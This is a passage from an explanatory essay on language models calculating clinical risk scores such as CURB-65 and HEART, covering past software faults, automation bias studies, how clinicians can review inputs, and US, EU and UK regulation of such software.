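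None of these statements from 2016 reports a confirmed case of harm, but this is only weak evidence that no one was harmed, because harm from a missed statin is hard to detect.

An earlier fault affected Down's syndrome screening at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, where software mishandled the mother's age, the main factor in the risk. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that the hospital had told 154 women they were at low risk when they were at high risk. The fault went unnoticed for four months, by which time the women were 18 to 35 weeks pregnant and had to decide late whether to have a diagnostic test. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* later reported that four of the women had given birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had belatedly decided to have abortions. It attributed the fault to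 the hospital's failure to protect its software against the millennium bug, the confusion of dates around the year 2000.

A person can cause a similar problem by entering the wrong data into a working calculator. The Great Yarmouth Mercury reported that a staff member at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital entered wrong information into the machine that calculates the same kind of risk, and several women received wrong results. The hospital gave them corrected figures and offered counselling.

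### Compared with what happens now

Without a language model, patients may still get an incorrect score, and often they get none. Ferreira Santos and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly used formal calculators for cardiovascular risk. Many of the others relied on their own judgement, which tends to underestimate risk, particularly in patients at higher risk. The language models in the SCORE2 study made the same kind of error.

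Prescribers also often get doses wrong for patients' kidney function. Across 30 studies of patients outside hospital, Thomas and colleagues found that a median of 24.9% (range 0.6% to 49.1%) had at least one prescription that was inappropriate for their kidney function. Most practices in England still receive an eGFR from the laboratory without a creatinine clearance. The MHRA cites a study of eight drugs in 80 UK practices, which found that the dose was too high for up to 40% of people aged 65 and over and up to 80% of those aged 85 and over. Software that calculated creatinine clearance for every older patient could prevent many of these errors, even if it sometimes misread a weight.

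The earlier illustration allows a rough comparison. The software gave 140 of 10,000 patients a wrong recommendation. Suppose that without it, clinicians would calculate the score correctly for half the patients and judge the other 5,000 by eye. The software would do worse only if those judgements put fewer than 140 of the 5,000, or 2.8%, on the wrong side of the threshold. Doctors are unlikely to be that accurate. When eight of them classified the SCORE2 vignettes, they agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

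However, the result depends on the invented error rate, and a chatbot working alone can be much worse. GPT-4o, the best model in the SCORE2 study, put a third of the vignettes in the wrong category when it had to do everything itself. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* reports that in Berlin, many models working alone matched or beat the treating physicians on the two scores that only require adding points. Their errors on the long equation for surgical risk tended to be overestimates. The case for replacing present practice is therefore much stronger for a tested system that calculates with code than for a general chatbot.

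A correct score can also be worse than a doctor's judgement. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* examined what happened to emergency patients with chest pain whom doctors had sent home under usual care, and what would have happened if doctors had followed the HEART score instead.

| Group | Patients | Major cardiac event within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home by doctors | 926 | 2.2% |
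| HEART score of 3 or less | 524 | 5.2% |
| – of these, sent home by doctors | 401 | 1.5% |
| – of these, kept in by doctors | 123 | 17.1% |

The doctors sent more patients home than the score would have, and fewer of the patients they sent home had an event. They had evidently seen something in the 123 patients that the score did not capture. Part of the gap may come from planned procedures on patients who stayed. Counting only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures, the rates were 0.5% for the doctors and 1.5% for the score, a difference that could be due to chance.

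HEART did better in a trial at nine Dutch hospitals, described in *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, where 2.0% of the patients it classed as low-risk had an event within six weeks. To judge whether automatic scores would help its patients, a hospital needs to know how well its own doctors do without them, and whether those doctors would still keep patients like those 123 in hospital after seeing a reassuring score of 3.

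## Who checks the score: review by clinicians and rules for the software

A doctor who sees only "CURB-65: 2" can accept the score, ignore it or work it out again from the notes. To catch an error without redoing the work, the doctor needs to see how the software arrived at the 2 and examine those steps critically. Regulators and developers count on clinicians to do this, so it matters how often they do.

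### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has pneumonia and a model calculates CURB-65 from her notes. The software could show this beside the score:

| Input | Value used | Time | Words in the note | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | No (assumed) | – | None found | 0 |
| Urea | 7.14 mmol/L, converted from a urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL | 3 November, 09:10 | "BUN 20" (unit assumed) | 1 |
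| Respiratory rate | 24 a minute | 3 November, 08:50 | "RR 24" | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 118/70 mmHg | 3 November, 08:50 | "BP 118/70" | 0 |
| Age | 70 years | 3 November | "70-year-old woman" | 1 |

It should also name the version of the rule (here the original 2003 cut-offs, with urea above 7 mmol/L) and give the total as "2, or 3 if the patient is confused".

Each item helps with a different kind of error. The unit can expose a weight in pounds recorded as kilograms, and the date can expose a blood test from the wrong visit. The quoted words show whether an illness belongs to the patient or to a relative. The version explains why a colleague who uses "over 20" for urea nitrogen gets a 1. The word "assumed" distinguishes a finding that nobody recorded from one that someone looked for. It matters most for this patient, because confusion would move her into the highest risk group. A doctor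 who has spoken to her can settle in seconds whether she is confused, which a reviewer can't do from the note alone.

A second language model is a poor substitute for that doctor when a note leaves out information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. They made pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error, and measured how often the checker gave the faulty note the lower mark. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight designs, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

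Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. A calculator has an advantage here because its form already lists the facts to look for. Human reviewers may not have particular trouble with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught them about as often as other errors.

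### How readily clinicians accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest in medicine. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A calculator that is usually right could build trust in the same way.

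Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

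However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so its result combines two effects. Wrong advice may have misled some doctors, while others lacked the help that the control group got from correct advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to separating deference to the AI from mistakes doctors would make anyway. In some consultations the system showed the doctor its suggested diagnosis, and in others it kept the suggestion hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and doctors who did not see it made that mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). Much of the apparent deference therefore comes from cases that mislead both doctors and models, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The same probably applies to calculators. For example,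 a hurried doctor may overlook high cholesterol in a patient who takes a statin, just as a model does.

Showing evidence beside an answer can help or mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the model's answer. The table covers the 48 decisions in which the doctor had initially been right and the model was wrong.

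| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Switched to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 |
| None supports the model | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 |

These counts are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. The doctors in this study also wrote down their own answer before they saw the model's, which may have made them less easily swayed by it than someone who sees the score first. A quotation beside an input carries the same risk. A reader who saw only "myocardial infarction" would probably have approved GPT-5's mistaken "old myocardial infarction". The software needs to quote the whole sentence, including the part where the treating doctors called a heart attack less likely.

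The form of the answer also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, doctors followed a model's wrong diagnosis and explanation 80.0% of the time when the diagnosis was at the top of a list of possibilities. They did so about as often when the model showed step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it gave its standard output (30.6%). A list of the inputs to a score may work better than step-by-step reasoning, because staff can compare each entry with the patient, whereas reasoning can persuade them even when it is wrong.

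There is less evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

The previous section's illustration assumed that clinicians act on 100 of 140 wrong recommendations, or 71%. Doctors in these experiments ended up with a language model's wrong answer at rates from about 25% to 80%, so that assumption is pessimistic but possible. None of the experiments used a calculator's score. Doctors usually have their own view of a diagnosis, but few could tell by instinct that a creatinine clearance of 41 should be 25.

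### Does checking use up the time saved?

If a doctor has to compare every input with the note, the software may save little time. Hospitals have already had this problem with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts in live use and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

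Long checks can also make reviewers less careful. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of data extraction from ultrasound reports, warns that routines with a lot of checking tire people and let more errors go unnoticed. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* lists the effort of checking among the main causes of over-reliance.

A more basic objection is that the doctor may add nothing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In trials with written cases, though, the doctor and the model have the same text. At the bedside, a doctor can also see whether a patient is confused or weighs 48 kg, which is the strongest reason to have a clinician check the inputs.

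Checking a score should also take less time than editing a letter. Assuming ten seconds per input, a clinician could check the five inputs of CURB-65 in less than a minute, but would need more than six minutes for the 38 items into which Ma and colleagues split the Caprini score.

A reviewer can save time by checking only the inputs that could change the decision. Let g be the calculator's rule, x the list of inputs and R(y) the risk group for a score of y. Input i needs checking if some other plausible value xᵢ′ would put the patient in a different group:

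R(g(x with xᵢ′ in place of xᵢ)) ≠ R(g(x))

CURB-65 has three groups (0–1, 2, and 3 or more), so the number of inputs to check depends on the score.

| Score shown | Inputs to check | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 4 | The criteria marked "no" |
| 2 | 5 | All of them |
| 3 | 3 | The criteria marked "yes" |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | None |

Considering only plausible values for each input shortens the list further. The 70-year-old woman scores 2, so in principle all five inputs matter. But her breathing rate of 24 and blood pressure of 118/70 are well clear of the cut-offs, and the note gives her age. That leaves confusion, which the note doesn't record, and urea, which at 7.14 is just above the limit. Vera Zúñiga's code used similar logic to decide which missing inputs to ask about.

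This shortcut has two weaknesses. It considers only one error at a time, so it would clear a patient whose score is 0 because the model missed two criteria. At the 2.53% error rate per input that Zhong and colleagues measured, about 0.6% of five-input cases would contain two or more errors if errors were independent, and more if they cluster. The shortcut also assumes the program is correct, so checking the inputs it selects would not reveal a fault like the misspelt liver disease key. A hospital can reduce both risks by having someone recalculate a random sample of scores in full.

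### A CURB-65 chatbot under US rules

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its answer. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, and it is not legally binding. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the table applies them to a chatbot that calculates CURB-65 from a patient's notes.

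| Criterion | The CURB-65 chatbot |
|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Met. Vital signs from a single visit are not normally a pattern |
| 2. It works with ordinary medical information | Met. Notes, laboratory results and guidelines qualify |
| 3. It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific output or directive | Not strictly met, because it gives a single score |
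| 4. The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation | Depends on what it displays and how urgent the decision is |

In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing held in March, an official said that FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements on software that gives a single risk score, provided that a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria other than the third. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so the same function is a device if a patient asks for the score.

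For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs, explain in plain language how the method works and how the developer validated it, and give the date or version of any guideline used. The output should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A display like the one above would provide most of the information about the patient, but the developer would also have to describe the intended patients and the evidence that the model reads notes accurately. Software that showed only the score "2" would very probably fail the criterion. FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, which is consistent with highlighting the inputs that could change the decision. At the briefing, FDA confirmed that software based on a language model can meet the criterion.

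FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It also argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper for this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, partly supports the concern. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), participants abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. This happened equally often with and without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

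Software that calculates CURB-65 probably does not count as a device in most cases. The score estimates the risk of death over 30 days, and a doctor deciding on admission usually has a minute to check its five inputs. FDA also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The HEART score is a less clear case. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that uses reported electrocardiogram changes and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, and HEART includes both kinds of information.

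### The same chatbot in the EU and the UK

The EU has no matching exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, and it belongs in a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. Devices in class IIa and above need approval from an independent assessor (a notified body). A chatbot sold for calculating CURB-65 would therefore need this approval no matter how clearly it showed its inputs. An assessor might put the chatbot above class IIa, because a doctor relying on a score that is too low could send home a patient who then dies. Transitional rules allow some older calculators that companies had placed in the lowest class to stay on the market until the end of 2028.

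An AI product that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changes to the device regulation, including its rules for classifying software.

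The UK's position is closer to the American one. Under the MHRA's guidance on medical software, a program that performs even a simple calculation to support a clinical decision is likely to be a medical device, particularly if the professional does not review the underlying data. A chatbot that reads the note and returns "2" would probably qualify, since the doctor may never look at the urea result. Displaying the inputs strengthens the argument that the doctor makes the decision, but the MHRA might still disagree.

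In all three systems, whether the device rules apply depends largely on the purpose for which the maker offers the product. A company that sells a pneumonia calculator has given it a medical purpose. A doctor can paste a patient's note into a general chatbot and get the same score, with the same risk to the patient, yet the chatbot may fall outside the rules because its maker never offered it for that use.

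### What developers ask of clinicians

Anthropic offers its models for medical work more openly. Ye and colleagues note that MedCalc-Bench was one of two medical benchmarks the company used when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% on the benchmark. Even if faulty labels lowered that result by as much as they lowered other models' results (16 to 23 points), about one in five of the clinical scores it calculated would still be wrong. The benchmark tests the model alone, so it does not measure how many of those errors a clinician would catch.

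Developers leave that task to their customers. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review healthcare advice or decisions that affect individuals before they become final. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Neither policy specifies which inputs the professional should see or how thorough the review should be. A doctor who glanced at a score of 2 and accepted it without seeing the inputs would arguably comply with both policies, but could not know that the software had only assumed the patient was not confused.
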